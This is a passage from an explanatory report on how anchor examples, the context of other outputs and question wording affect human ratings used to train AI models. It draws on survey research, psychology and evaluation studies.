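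The style of the examples may matter too. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, used software to turn written survey answers into scores from 1 to 5. The software compared each answer with five anchor statements, one per score, and averaged the scores, giving more weight to those whose statements were most similar to the answer. In a pilot with only 17 test answers, everyday statements about frustration or delight gave the right score 29 percentage points more often than formal survey phrases, a difference of about five answers. Examples may affect people differently from software that measures text similarity. In a larger test on eight topics, the share of exactly right scores ranged from 33 to 90 per cent, which also suggests that examples can work well for one subject and badly for another.

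### An example at each end

Examples at both ends of a scale can make different people's ratings comparable. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a scale from 0 to 100 on which one annotator uses only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. Suppose the first annotator gives a terrible output 0 and a perfect output 10, and the second gives the same two outputs 90 and 100. If the first then gives a new output 6 and the second gives it 94, the first has placed it six tenths of the way from terrible to perfect, and the second only four tenths. The first annotator therefore thinks better of the new output, despite scoring it 88 points lower.

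This works if the two annotators' numbers differ only by a shift and a stretch, because two shared points are enough to calculate both. Everyone must also agree on the best and worst outputs, as in the proof by Craig Boutilier (2003) that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that a developer can come close to this agreement in machine translation by showing annotators a correct translation and an incorrect one.

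The condition fails for open-ended tasks such as writing stories or chatting, because excellent outputs can be very different from one another and people don't agree on the best. On the bluntness scale, for example, no pair of examples can be the best and the worst for both someone whose ideal point is 2 and someone whose ideal point is 9. Of the four replies, the first person will like the one at 10 least, and the second will like the one at 1 least.

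Two people with different tastes can still agree that the reply at 10 is the bluntest and the reply at 1 the gentlest. These end examples can therefore make their placements comparable, but not how much they enjoy each reply. If one person's ideal point is 2 and the other's is 9, the developer learns that the second wants a much blunter assistant, but not which of them would be more annoyed by a reply at 6.

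If only the ends of the scale have examples, annotators can still disagree about the middle. One might rate a moderately direct reply 4 and another might rate it 7, even though both accept the examples at 1 and 10. Adding examples at 4 and 7 limits this disagreement, because neighbouring examples are then only three points apart.

### Letting each person place the examples

Fixed anchor examples only work if people accept the stated positions. An annotator who thinks the reply at 7 is fairly mild may adopt the developer's scale or keep using their own, and their answers will not show which. Anchoring vignettes avoid this problem by having each person place the examples. King, Murray and colleagues developed them for international surveys in order to compare answers across cultures, as described in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*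 (2004). People rate their own situation, then use the same scale to rate several fictional people described in short passages.

One set of five descriptions was about how much say people have in getting the government to deal with their problems. Everyone described lacks clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to help and looks certain to win, while Moses cannot vote and suffers in silence. Moses's situation is the same for every respondent, so if one says he has "little say" and another says "no say at all", they are probably using the words differently. The researchers can then correct the respondents' other answers for that difference.

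The correction replaces each person's answer with its place among their own ratings of the examples. With three examples, there are seven possible places. Place 1 is below the lowest example, 2 is level with it, 3 is between the lowest and the middle one, and so on up to 7, which is above the highest. In this invented case, two users say how blunt the assistant should be and then rate a gentle, a middling and a blunt reply on the same scale.

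| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Where the assistant should be | 6 | 4 |
| Gentle reply | 4 | 1 |
| Middling reply | 7 | 3 |
| Blunt reply | 10 | 5 |
| Corrected answer | 3 (between gentle and middling) | 5 (between middling and blunt) |

The first user wants a gentler reply than the middling one, and the second wants a blunter reply than it. The correction therefore reverses the order of their original ratings, 6 and 4, by which the first user seemed to want the blunter assistant.

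If each user's steps are equal, the developer can calculate a more exact position with a formula that King and colleagues give for two examples:

position = (answer − lower example) / (higher example − lower example)

With the gentle and blunt replies as the two examples, the first user's ideal point is (6 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 0.33, and the second's is (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75. The middling reply partly checks the assumption of equal steps, and both users place it exactly halfway between the other two. If one had placed it halfway and the other near the top, a shift and a stretch could not have made their scales match.

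In a test with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did, but the correction reversed that order. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own influence below that of Moses. The researchers had no independent measure of influence to compare with either result, but the corrected one is much easier to believe, since Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election.

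The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the examples, and that everyone sees the same amount of the property in each example, apart from random error. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions with older people in eight African and Asian countries, using questions about mobility and mental ability. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries. The second assumption held within some countries but not others.

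Meeting one of the two assumptions can also make the other harder to meet. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a detailed description helps everyone picture the same patient, but the extra details may make the patient seem unlike the reader, who may then apply a different standard. With AI outputs, people see the reply itself instead of a description, which should help them all understand the example in the same way. It is less certain that they will judge it by the standard they use for replies to their own messages. Someone may give a reply to a stranger's letter a 5, but give the same reply an 8 when the letter is their own.

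Some people also give two examples the same rating or put them in an unexpected order, as *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* notes. If a user rates both the gentle and the middling reply 4 and wants the assistant at 4, the corrected answer could be anything from 2 to 4. The extra ratings also take time. Partly to reduce that time, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures instead of text in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*. With a statistical model from King and colleagues, only a sample of respondents has to rate the examples. The model estimates how different kinds of people use the scale, so it can correct for differences between age groups, for instance, but not for one person's unusual way of using it.

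The order of the tasks also differs from that used with fixed anchor examples. King and colleagues recommend that people rate themselves first and then see the examples in random order. If an annotator sees fixed examples before answering, their answer may be drawn towards those examples.

### From positions to choices

Once outputs have positions and people have ideal points, a developer can predict which of two outputs a person will choose. A common assumption is that people tend to choose whichever output is closer to their ideal point. If the outputs are at positions a and b and the ideal point is θ, the chance of choosing the first is:

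P(a over b) = σ(β[(b − θ)² − (a − θ)²])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β measures how reliably the person picks the closer output. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with an output's score set to −β times its squared distance from the ideal point.

Suppose a person with an ideal point of 6 and a β of 0.5 chooses between replies at 7 and 4. The squared distances from the ideal point are 1 and 4, and their difference, 3, multiplied by β is 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the person should choose the reply at 7 about 82 per cent of the time.

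Suppose the developer carelessly placed the first reply at 7, when most people would put it at 8.5. Its squared distance from 6 is then 6.25, so the number inside σ is 0.5 × (4 − 6.25), or −1.125, and the person chooses it 25 per cent of the time. If the developer still believes the reply is at 7, then with β at 0.5 that share implies an ideal point of about 5.1 rather than 6. The developer would therefore make the assistant gentler than this person wants.

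If a person always picks the reply closest to their ideal point, a choice between replies at 4 and 7 shows only whether that point is above or below the midpoint, 5.5. Picking 7 from the full set of four puts it between 5.5 and 8.5. The developer could then offer replies at 6 and 8 to find out whether it is above or below 7. King and colleagues found that asking people which description was closest to their own situation worked less well than having them rate each one, partly because people found it hard to remember and assess all the descriptions at once. Four short replies on a screen should be easier to compare, though four long ones might not be.

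Ideal points also explain why "more is better" can be a poor model of what people want. The person in the example chooses 7 over 4 most of the time, and would choose 7 over 10 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A reward model that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each step of bluntness cannot predict both preferences. A more flexible reward model can learn that bluntness helps up to a point and then hurts, but only if its training pairs include replies that are too blunt.

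The formula treats a reply that is two points too blunt as being as bad as one that is two points too gentle, which may be wrong for many people. Thurstone preferred to let people mark every statement they agreed with, which shows how far they will go in each direction. Someone whose favourite reply is at 6 might accept anything from 2 to 7, and a developer who knew this would be careful about going higher.

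### Checking the examples with AI judges

Developers who use AI models as judges also need to know whether the judges can tell the examples apart. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) took 500 questions from each of three question-answering tests. Four small AI models rated one known correct and one known wrong answer to each question for truthfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, both with and without seeing the test's correct answer.

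| | Average rating of correct answers | Average rating of wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges do not see the correct answer | 3.91 | 2.32 | 1.59 |
| Judges see the correct answer | 4.90 | 1.60 | 3.30 |

The known answers were supposed to mark the high and low ends of the scale, but when the judges could not see the correct answer, they placed the known answers less than half as far apart as when they could. They gave the correct answers a 4 or 5 only 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 97.5 per cent when they could see the correct answer. The standard checks on the statistical model did not reveal the problem because they test whether the calculation has settled on stable results, not whether the ratings measure truthfulness.

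The researchers fixed the ends of their scale with the ratings from the second row, but the judges rated all the other answers without help. The judges had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and current models would probably separate the answers better. Any developer can check this by mixing known examples, without their labels, into the outputs that a judge rates. If an AI judge places the replies from positions 4 and 10 only two points apart, it will also place other replies too close together.

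For bluntness, the developer has no correct answer to show the judge. The best available standard is where people place the replies, which is another reason to have enough people place them at the start.

### Finding dimensions automatically

A developer may not know which dimensions matter. *From Weights to Words* describes a way to find them with a language model. The model reads pairs of options and writes reasons for choosing each one. It then groups the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, names each dimension and describes its two poles. Next, it compares pairs of options on each dimension, and the Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into positions. The researchers then find a direction for each dimension in the numerical representation of the options, which lets them estimate the positions of new options.

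One dimension for films was emotional depth, with *Meet the Spartans* (2008) at the low end and *The Color Purple* (1985) at the high end. For wines, the floral dimension ran from Barolo to Riesling from Alsace or Gewürztraminer. These examples convey the idea quickly but would make poor anchors, because a parody and a historical drama differ in almost every way, and Barolo is red while the other two wines are white. A language model can suggest the dimension, but the developer still has to write examples that differ only on that dimension.

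In a test of the dimensions, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. Each person made 20 choices. Some also reviewed the model's inferences, keeping each one, removing it or changing its level. The table shows the change in how often the model predicted choices it had not seen.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
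| Adding inferences that people kept or removed | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding inferences whose levels people could change | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The discovered dimensions did about as well on films as the ten directions along which the options varied most, and better on dilemmas. Those ten directions are a harder baseline to beat than random ones. People's corrections helped most when the model had data on only a few choices, which is when a developer would need them most.

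People in every version of the experiment also preferred the summaries of their tastes that used their corrections. This included the people who kept or removed inferences about films, even though their corrections did not improve predictions. Someone's agreement with a description of their preferences is therefore weak evidence that the description will predict their choices.

The method did less well on outputs from language models. It found 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, but these covered only 6 per cent of the variation between outputs, compared with 15 to 17 per cent in the other three domains. They also overlapped more, and the researchers did not test them on people. The model also assumes that a person likes each property steadily more or steadily less as it increases, so it could learn that someone likes bluntness but not that they prefer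 a bluntness of 6.

### What people want and how much it matters

Two people can have the same ideal points and still choose different outputs, because they care about different dimensions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a person's preferences by the position they want on each dimension and a weight for how much that dimension matters to them. The weights add up to 1. An output gets a grade from 0 to 5 on each dimension for how well it matches the wanted position, and its overall score is the weighted average of these grades.

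Suppose two users both want bluntness at 6 and little jargon, but the first gives bluntness a weight of 0.8 and jargon 0.2, while the second has the opposite weights. One reply is as blunt as they want (a grade of 5) but uses too much jargon (a grade of 2). Another is too gentle (2) but uses as little jargon as they want (5). For the first user, the first reply scores 4.4 and the second 2.6. For the second user, the scores are reversed. A developer who asked only for ideal points would see no difference between these users.

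The β in the ideal-point formula cannot replace a question about importance, because it also depends on how consistently the person chooses. But people asked directly how much each dimension matters may overstate the importance of those that sound admirable. A developer can test the stated weights with pairs like the two replies above, where the person has to give up one quality to get the other.

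Li and colleagues built their preference profiles with AI-generated characters and simulated users, so their work offers a way to describe preferences but not evidence about what people prefer. They did ask three people which dimensions mattered in 20 situations, and the three agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.463. The scales a query should include may not be obvious even to careful readers.

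Both the position a user wants and the weight can change with the situation. In one of the study's examples, a user named Alice wants precise medical terms when she is studying for an exam and plain language when she has a medical emergency. A question about how blunt an assistant should be is similarly unclear if it doesn't say whether the user is sharing a first draft or a letter they have to send in ten minutes.

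## How the examples shown change the answers

Anchor examples should give people a shared idea of what a 4 or a 7 means, but they can also change the answer. An annotator may give the same reply a 5 beside one set of examples and a 7 beside another, even though their taste has not changed. Other outputs on the screen, or ones the annotator read a minute earlier, can have the same effect.

### Anchoring, contrast and assimilation

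The anchoring effect is the tendency for people's answers to shift towards a number or example they have already seen. Suppose annotators score replies to a panicking user from 0 to 100, and the screen shows one reply already scored 90. An annotator who would otherwise have given the next reply 60 might start from 90, go down because the new reply is worse, and stop at 72. This is most likely when people have no clear number in mind.

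The contrast effect is a shift in an item's rating away from the other items. After three excellent replies, a decent one may look poor and get a 5 instead of a 7. One annotator who worked on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they might have after more objective ones.

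Assimilation is the opposite, a shift towards the other items. Someone who has just read a very warm reply may find a neutral one fairly warm too. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) attributes assimilation to people attending to what two items have in common. Assimilation is therefore more likely when an example resembles the output, or when the output is hard to judge. Contrast is more likely when the example is extreme or obviously different.

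It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger. Mathur and colleagues looked for both in existing data by predicting each answer from the same person's previous answer and an expert or average judgement of the item. When people rated translations from 0 to 100, their scores moved towards the previous score. The effect was small, but translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after one from the top third than after one from the bottom third. The effect faded as people got used to the task.

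Two tasks with only two possible answers showed the opposite effect. Among the more accurate workers, the odds of giving the same answer twice in a row were about 43 per cent lower than expected when they judged which of two events came first, and 16 per cent lower when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a "no" is due after several "yes" answers. Ratings of emotion in headlines showed no clear effect among the more accurate workers, perhaps because people rated six other qualities before returning to the same one.

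### A reference reply worth 100

In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested anchoring in ratings of chatbot replies. They trained three small models on Reddit conversations and recruited 77 crowd workers. Each worker judged 50 sets of replies for readability and coherence (how well each reply fitted the conversation). The workers used magnitude estimation, which let them give any number as a rating.

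The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half the workers saw a reference reply, taken from the real conversation, with a stated value of 100 for both qualities. The others saw no reference reply or value. Within each half, some workers rated both qualities on one screen and others rated them on separate screens. Each of the four groups had 18 to 22 people.

The table gives each result without the reference, then with it. The intraclass correlation measures consistency. It is close to 1 when differences between the outputs explain nearly all the variation in the ratings, and close to 0 when they explain almost none.

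| Questions on each screen | Average rating | Consistency, readability | Consistency, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58.9 → 72.9 | 0.74 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| One | 61.3 → 69.0 | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.15 → 0.73 |

Workers who saw the reference gave higher ratings, closer to 100, and were more consistent in three of the four comparisons. Ratings rose more for readability than for coherence (18 points versus 10 when both questions were on one screen). Santhanam and colleagues conclude that anchoring affected the ratings and may explain the higher consistency.

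The higher average is weaker evidence of anchoring because some of the rise may have come simply from the reference setting the scale. Workers without a reference had no instructions about what 100 or any other number meant. If a few of them assumed a ten-point scale and wrote 6 or 7, they would have lowered their group's average without thinking less of the replies.

Nearly all of the rise came from people who took longer than average. With both questions on one screen, the slower workers averaged 39.7 without the reference and 72.4 with it, while the faster workers averaged 71.2 and 73.5. On separate screens, the slower workers averaged 58.8 without the reference and 83.0 with it, and the faster workers 62.0 and 64.0. The four groups included only 27 slower workers, with four in the smallest group, so two or three people with unusual habits could have produced much of the result. With both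 questions on one screen, the averages also differed sharply among workers who had evaluated conversations before (38.4 without the reference and 74.4 with it), but those groups had five and four people.

The reference reply and the number 100 always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the study as exploratory.

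### Agreement and accuracy

Santhanam and colleagues were responding to *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018), which treated the same kind of consistency as a good result. In that study, crowd workers judged 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences. Some workers used a six-point scale, and others used magnitude estimation with a reference output. In the third method, also called RankME, workers used magnitude estimation to judge the three systems' outputs relative to one another. This table gives the intraclass correlations when workers judged each quality in a separate task.

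| Quality judged | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Novikova and colleagues concluded that the new method gave more reliable ratings. But switching from a six-point scale to magnitude estimation changed both the kind of scale and the presence of a reference, so either could explain the gain. The gain also depended on asking about each quality separately. When workers judged all three qualities together, the six-point scale was the most consistent for informativeness, at 0.93, compared with 0.59 and 0.72 for the other two methods.

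A reference can raise agreement between annotators for a good reason or a bad one. Suppose a user asks how to calm down before an exam. One output suggests breathing exercises in clumsy prose, and another suggests a walk and a clear revision plan. Without a reference, one annotator rates the outputs 80 and 60, and another rates them 60 and 80. When the developer shows them a reference that recommends breathing exercises, both rate the outputs 90 and 60. The matching ratings could result from the annotators realising that the user needed help within minutes, which made a revision plan beside the point, or from them simply marking down the output that looked less like the reference.

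A simple pull towards 100 wouldn't by itself explain higher consistency, though. If everyone moved every rating halfway towards 100, the differences between people would shrink, but so would the differences between outputs, and the intraclass correlation would stay about the same. The correlation would rise only if the reference reduced disagreement more than it reduced the differences between outputs, as a shared unit would, or if it gave people a common reason to rate some outputs above others, such as a shared liking for outputs that resemble the reference.

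To tell these apart, a developer needs a standard independent of the ratings, such as faults planted in some replies. The developer can remove an essential step from a reply and check whether annotators who see the reference are better at telling the damaged copy from the original. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) used planted errors in this way. When an AI model highlighted possible errors, annotators agreed much more with one another, which could have meant that they were copying the highlights. But they were evidently still reading the text, because they passed 69 per cent of checks on errors that the AI had not highlighted, compared with 65 per cent for annotators who saw no highlights.

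Another option is to swap the reference for a different one of equal quality. In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) gave four groups of five people the same 100 machine translations from Chinese, and each group compared them with a different professional translation. The groups' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you". It averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference had nearly the same wording, and 2.0, 2.0 and 2.8 in the groups whose references expressed the idea differently. Pairs of people agreed slightly more when they had the same reference (weighted kappa of 0.373) than when they had different ones (0.330).

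Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the same data in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and found errors in the statistics. Once these were corrected, the difference in agreement was no longer significant. They also argued that the gap of 0.76 between the groups' averages could be ordinary disagreement, because the averages of individual people in one group differed by as much as 0.97. That comparison overstates how much chance can explain, because an average over five people should vary much less than one person's average. The spread within the groups suggests that chance alone would produce a gap of only about 0.3, so the references probably did make some groups stricter than others.

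In a new experiment, Ma and colleagues had professional translators correct each machine translation, changing only what was wrong. Raters scored the machine translations against an ordinary reference in one set of ratings and against the corrected versions in another. If people reward resemblance to the reference, a good translation with unusual wording should score poorly against the ordinary reference and well against its corrected version. This hardly ever happened. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for translations from Chinese and 0.854 for translations into Spanish, with each score averaged over at least 15 people.

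The two studies can be reconciled. A correlation doesn't change if a reference makes everyone stricter by the same amount, so references may shift the level of the ratings while leaving the order of the outputs almost intact. A developer could then compare outputs that people rated beside the same reference, but not outputs rated beside different ones. Even the order is less reliable for chatbot replies, because two good answers to a request for advice may have nothing in common, whereas a translation is at least meant to convey the same meaning as its reference. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment that used corrected versions on open-ended replies.

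### Scoring an output by its rank and range

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a rule in the 1960s that predicts how large a contrast effect should be. According to his range–frequency theory, people place an item partly by where it lies between the worst and best items they have seen, and partly by how many of the items it beats:

range = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

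frequency = number of items below it / (number of items − 1)

The judgement is a weighted average of the two. With equal weights and a scale from one to ten, it becomes:

score = 1 + 9 × (range + frequency) / 2

Suppose an output is worth 5 on some true measure of quality, and two annotators see it in different company.

| Values of the outputs seen | Range | Frequency | Score of the output worth 5 |
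|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 5, 10 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 6.3 |
| 0, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4.4 |

The same output scores almost two points lower because the second annotator saw more outputs better than it. The rule can also put outputs in the wrong order. The second annotator would give the output worth 6 a score of just under 6.0, which is lower than the 6.3 the first annotator gave the output worth 5. Each annotator ranks their own outputs correctly, so the error appears only when the developer pools the scores.

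Examples at the two ends of the scale would not have prevented this, because both annotators saw outputs worth 0 and 10. Such examples show annotators the range of outputs but not how often each level appears. An uneven set of examples can skew ratings in the same way. If a developer adds three blunt replies and only one gentle one to a bluntness scale, a middling reply is blunter than only one of the four examples and may seem gentler than it is. Evenly spaced examples reduce this problem, but the outputs that people rate will rarely be evenly spaced.

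The equal weights are a convenience, and the real effect may be far smaller. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators gave scores from 0 to 100 to English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and a human, with one to four translations on a screen. The same system appeared beside different neighbours, so the researchers could compare its scores beside stronger and weaker translations. Stronger neighbours lowered its score by about 0.5 points on average, a tiny contrast effect compared with the fifth of the scale in the invented example. Unlike annotators who rate a chatbot's tone by feel, the translators marked the errors in each translation before scoring it and had a written description of each band of scores, both of which tie a score to the text itself.

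The same data weakly suggest assimilation. The best and worst systems were 22.4 points apart when translators saw one translation at a time, but 16.5 to 18.7 points apart when they saw two to four together, although contrast should have widened the gap. Zouhar and colleagues also found that scores on the same screen were closer together than scores on different screens. They interpreted this as greater consistency, but assimilation could equally explain it. Translators also marked fewer errors per passage when they saw several translations (1.3 to 1.6, compared with 1.9 for one at a time), so the gap may have narrowed simply because they missed some of the worst system's faults.

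### Decoys and middle options

Contrast effects also occur when people choose. The best known is the decoy effect, which needs three options. Suppose people split evenly between an accurate but dry reply and a friendly one that leaves out a detail. The developer then adds a third reply that leaves out two details and is a little less friendly than the second, though still friendlier than the dry one. Hardly anyone will choose the third reply, but it may lead more people to choose the second, perhaps because the second is clearly better than the third in every way.

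Models with fixed scores, such as Bradley–Terry and its extension to larger sets, can't produce this result. They assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that a third option never changes the odds between the other two. A new option can therefore only take choices away. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, drop the assumption by letting an option's score depend on its company:

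score of A in a set = A's own score + a term for each other option + a term for each pair of other options + …

In a decoy effect, the term for the decoy is positive. If the dry and friendly replies both score 0 and the decoy scores −3, each of the two good replies would get 48.8 per cent of the choices with fixed scores. If the decoy adds 0.4 to the friendly reply's score, that reply gets 58.7 per cent, the dry one 39.3 per cent and the decoy 2.0 per cent.

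An increase of that size is realistic for the original experiments, in which the decoy raised the share of the option it resembled by roughly nine percentage points on average. Huber, Payne and Puto introduced the design in 1982, using products such as beers, cars and restaurants. Later attempts often failed. Yang and Lynn report in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) that only 11 of 91 attempts to produce the effect gave a reliable result. In *The Limits of Attraction*, published the same year, Frederick, Lee and Baskin found the effect when options were described by numbers, such as a price and a quality rating, but rarely when people saw pictures or tried the product. Huber and colleagues replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse and don't already have a strong preference.

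If they are right, decoys should have little influence on most choices between AI outputs. Replies don't come with scores for friendliness and accuracy, so an annotator may not notice that one is worse than another in every respect. A decoy is more likely to affect the choice when it is obviously worse, for example when the third output is a shortened or slightly damaged copy of one of the others.

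The compromise effect is people's tendency to favour an option more when it is the middle one. In the standard example, given in *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017), people choosing among a mediocre option for $10, a good one for $15 and an excellent one for $20 tend to choose the good one. If the options are instead the good one, the excellent one and an outstanding one for $25, they are more likely to choose the excellent one. Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992) describes an experiment in which people split evenly between a cheap camera and a better one. When another group could also choose a much more expensive camera, 57 per cent chose the middle one, 22 per cent the cheapest and 21 per cent the most expensive.

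Suppose a developer uses example replies to find out how blunt an assistant should be. They offer replies at 4 and 7 on the bluntness scale, then add one at 10. People whose ideal point is 9 or 10 should switch from the reply at 7 to the new one, so fewer people should choose 7 relative to 4. If more do instead, people are being drawn to the middle option. This may be sensible, since someone who isn't sure what they want could take the range of replies as a clue to what is normal. But if the developer had offered replies at 1, 4 and 7, the same people's choices might have led them to conclude that the assistant should be at 4.

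No published experiment seems to have tested either effect on people who choose between chatbot replies. The closest work with people concerns other tasks. Zouhar and colleagues' translators gave scores rather than choosing between translations, and the weaker translations were not designed as decoys. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, found that common biases significantly reduced the quality of crowd workers' judgements about whether documents were relevant to a search. According to *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024), Eickhoff's study included a decoy document. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that human preferences for text violate the independence assumption, but its argument is about models of choice and it does not measure the effect of decoys.

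Other studies used AI models instead of human annotators. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had Llama 3 models judge sets of three outputs and checked whether replacing the third output reversed the order of the first two. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) repeated the design of Huber and colleagues with language models as the shoppers. These results may matter to developers who use AI judges, but they are a poor guide to how people respond. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers in 19 new studies with those of AI models that had each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation was only 0.20, and the models were too rational, among other distortions, so simulated annotators could easily miss an effect that real ones would show.

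### Reducing the effects of examples

A developer can show several examples at each position. If the only reply at 7 is about a job application, annotators may treat any businesslike reply as a 7. Three replies at 7 on different subjects make it clearer that bluntness is what they share. In Fomicheva and Specia's study, people might have been more forgiving of unusual wording if they had seen all four reference translations. But extra examples give annotators more to read, and they may skip some. The examples can also share a fault, especially if the same person or model wrote them all, and they don't reduce the influence of the number itself. Adding examples at only some positions may even create a new frequency effect.

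If every annotator sees the same example, it influences them all in the same direction, so adding annotators won't remove the effect. In data from Mathur and colleagues, workers had all rated translations in the same order, and averaging 15 people's scores reduced the effect of the previous translation only from 0.18 to 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers recommend a separate random order for each person, so that the effects largely cancel out. A developer can also randomize anchor examples by preparing, say, five replies for each position on the rating scale and showing each annotator one of them at random. Comparing the ratings of annotators who saw different replies then shows how much the choice of example matters.

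Random assignment gives the average answer over the pool of examples, not the answer people would give without examples. If each of the five replies at 7 makes people about one point stricter, the average answer will also be about one point stricter. Random assignment also doesn't correct any one person's answers, which is a problem if the developer wants to adapt the assistant to each user. Agreement between annotators will probably fall because they no longer all see the same examples. A developer who chooses the design with the highest agreement would therefore tend to reject the one that handles this bias best.

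Annotators can also judge before they see the examples, as King and colleagues recommend for anchoring vignettes. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, participants compared two replies and first said whether anything in either felt manipulative or deceptive, which showed what they noticed without help. If they saw nothing wrong, the moderator gave them the definition of the behaviour in question.

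The drawback is that the first answers lack the shared meaning the examples were supposed to supply, so one person's 6 may again be another's 4. People may also stick to their first answer after seeing the examples in order to seem consistent. And the method works only once per scale, because annotators will remember the examples when they answer later queries. A developer with enough annotators could instead have half of them answer before seeing the examples and half afterwards. If the average ideal point for bluntness is 5.2 in the first group and 6.4 in the second, the examples have moved it by about 1.2 points. The developer would still need one of the outside checks, such as having both groups choose between real replies at 5 and 6.5, to tell whether the examples distorted the answers or helped people understand the scale.

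## How the wording of the question changes the answers

Two questions with the same logical meaning can get different answers. In 1941, the survey researcher Donald Rugg published an experiment in which interviewers asked some Americans, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and asked others whether it should forbid them. According to CBS News, 75 per cent would "not allow" the speeches, but only 54 per cent would "forbid" them. Both answers describe the same policy, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, the change of verb caused the 21-point gap.

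A developer can ask annotators whether an assistant should be allowed to give a certain reply, or whether it should be forbidden from giving it. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators would not allow the reply, but only 40 per cent would forbid it. A developer who follows the majority would block the reply after asking the first question but keep it after asking the second.

### Why "forbid" and "allow" differ

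Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) describes a similar common assumption, that the verbs sound extreme and people avoid agreeing with them.

*Not forbidding isn't allowing* offers a different explanation, supported by four experiments with 1,008 German adults. People who don't care about an issue want neither to forbid something nor to allow it, so they answer "no" to both questions. On this account, Rugg's figures would mean that 54 per cent wanted to forbid the speeches, 25 per cent wanted to allow them, and the other 21 per cent had no firm view. A developer could find annotators with no firm view by asking each annotator both questions, some time apart.

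A general habit of saying "yes" can't explain the result, because it would raise the combined total of the two "yes" answers above 100 per cent, and they add up to only 79.

The choice between "forbid" and "allow" could change the opinion that people form or only how they turn it into a "yes" or "no". Holleman (1999) set out to separate these possibilities in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, and experiments suggest that the verb changes only how people turn their opinion into an answer. If that also holds for AI outputs, questions using either verb should produce roughly the same ranking of replies from most to least acceptable. But the share of people who object to a given reply will depend on the verb, so a cut-off of 50 per cent has no special meaning.

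Nearly all of this evidence comes from opinion surveys. In 2024, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research on how the wording or reading level of the questions annotators are asked affects their answers. They suspect it would help to follow the usual survey advice to use unambiguous terms and write at or below an eighth-grade reading level (age 13 or 14). Ghafouri and colleagues found in a small survey that changing the wording of the items people rate can also shift their ratings.

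### Three questions about the same paths

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested how much a developer can change people's choices by changing only the question. They first taught people a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Players lose a point for each move, earn a point for each coin, and earn 50 points for reaching the destination, which ends the game. People then looked at pairs of short paths and chose one from each pair. A learning algorithm used only these choices to estimate how many points everything in the game was worth.

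To do this, the algorithm has to assume a rule for how people choose. The most common assumption is partial return, where people add up the points earned along each path. Another is regret, where people look at how many points the vehicle lost by not making the best possible moves.

Suppose two paths start ten moves from the destination, so driving straight there would earn 40 points. On the first path, the vehicle makes three moves towards the destination and has −3 points so far. On the second, it makes three moves away and collects the only two coins on the map, so it has −1. But it is now 13 moves from the destination and can finish with at most 36 points, a regret of 4.

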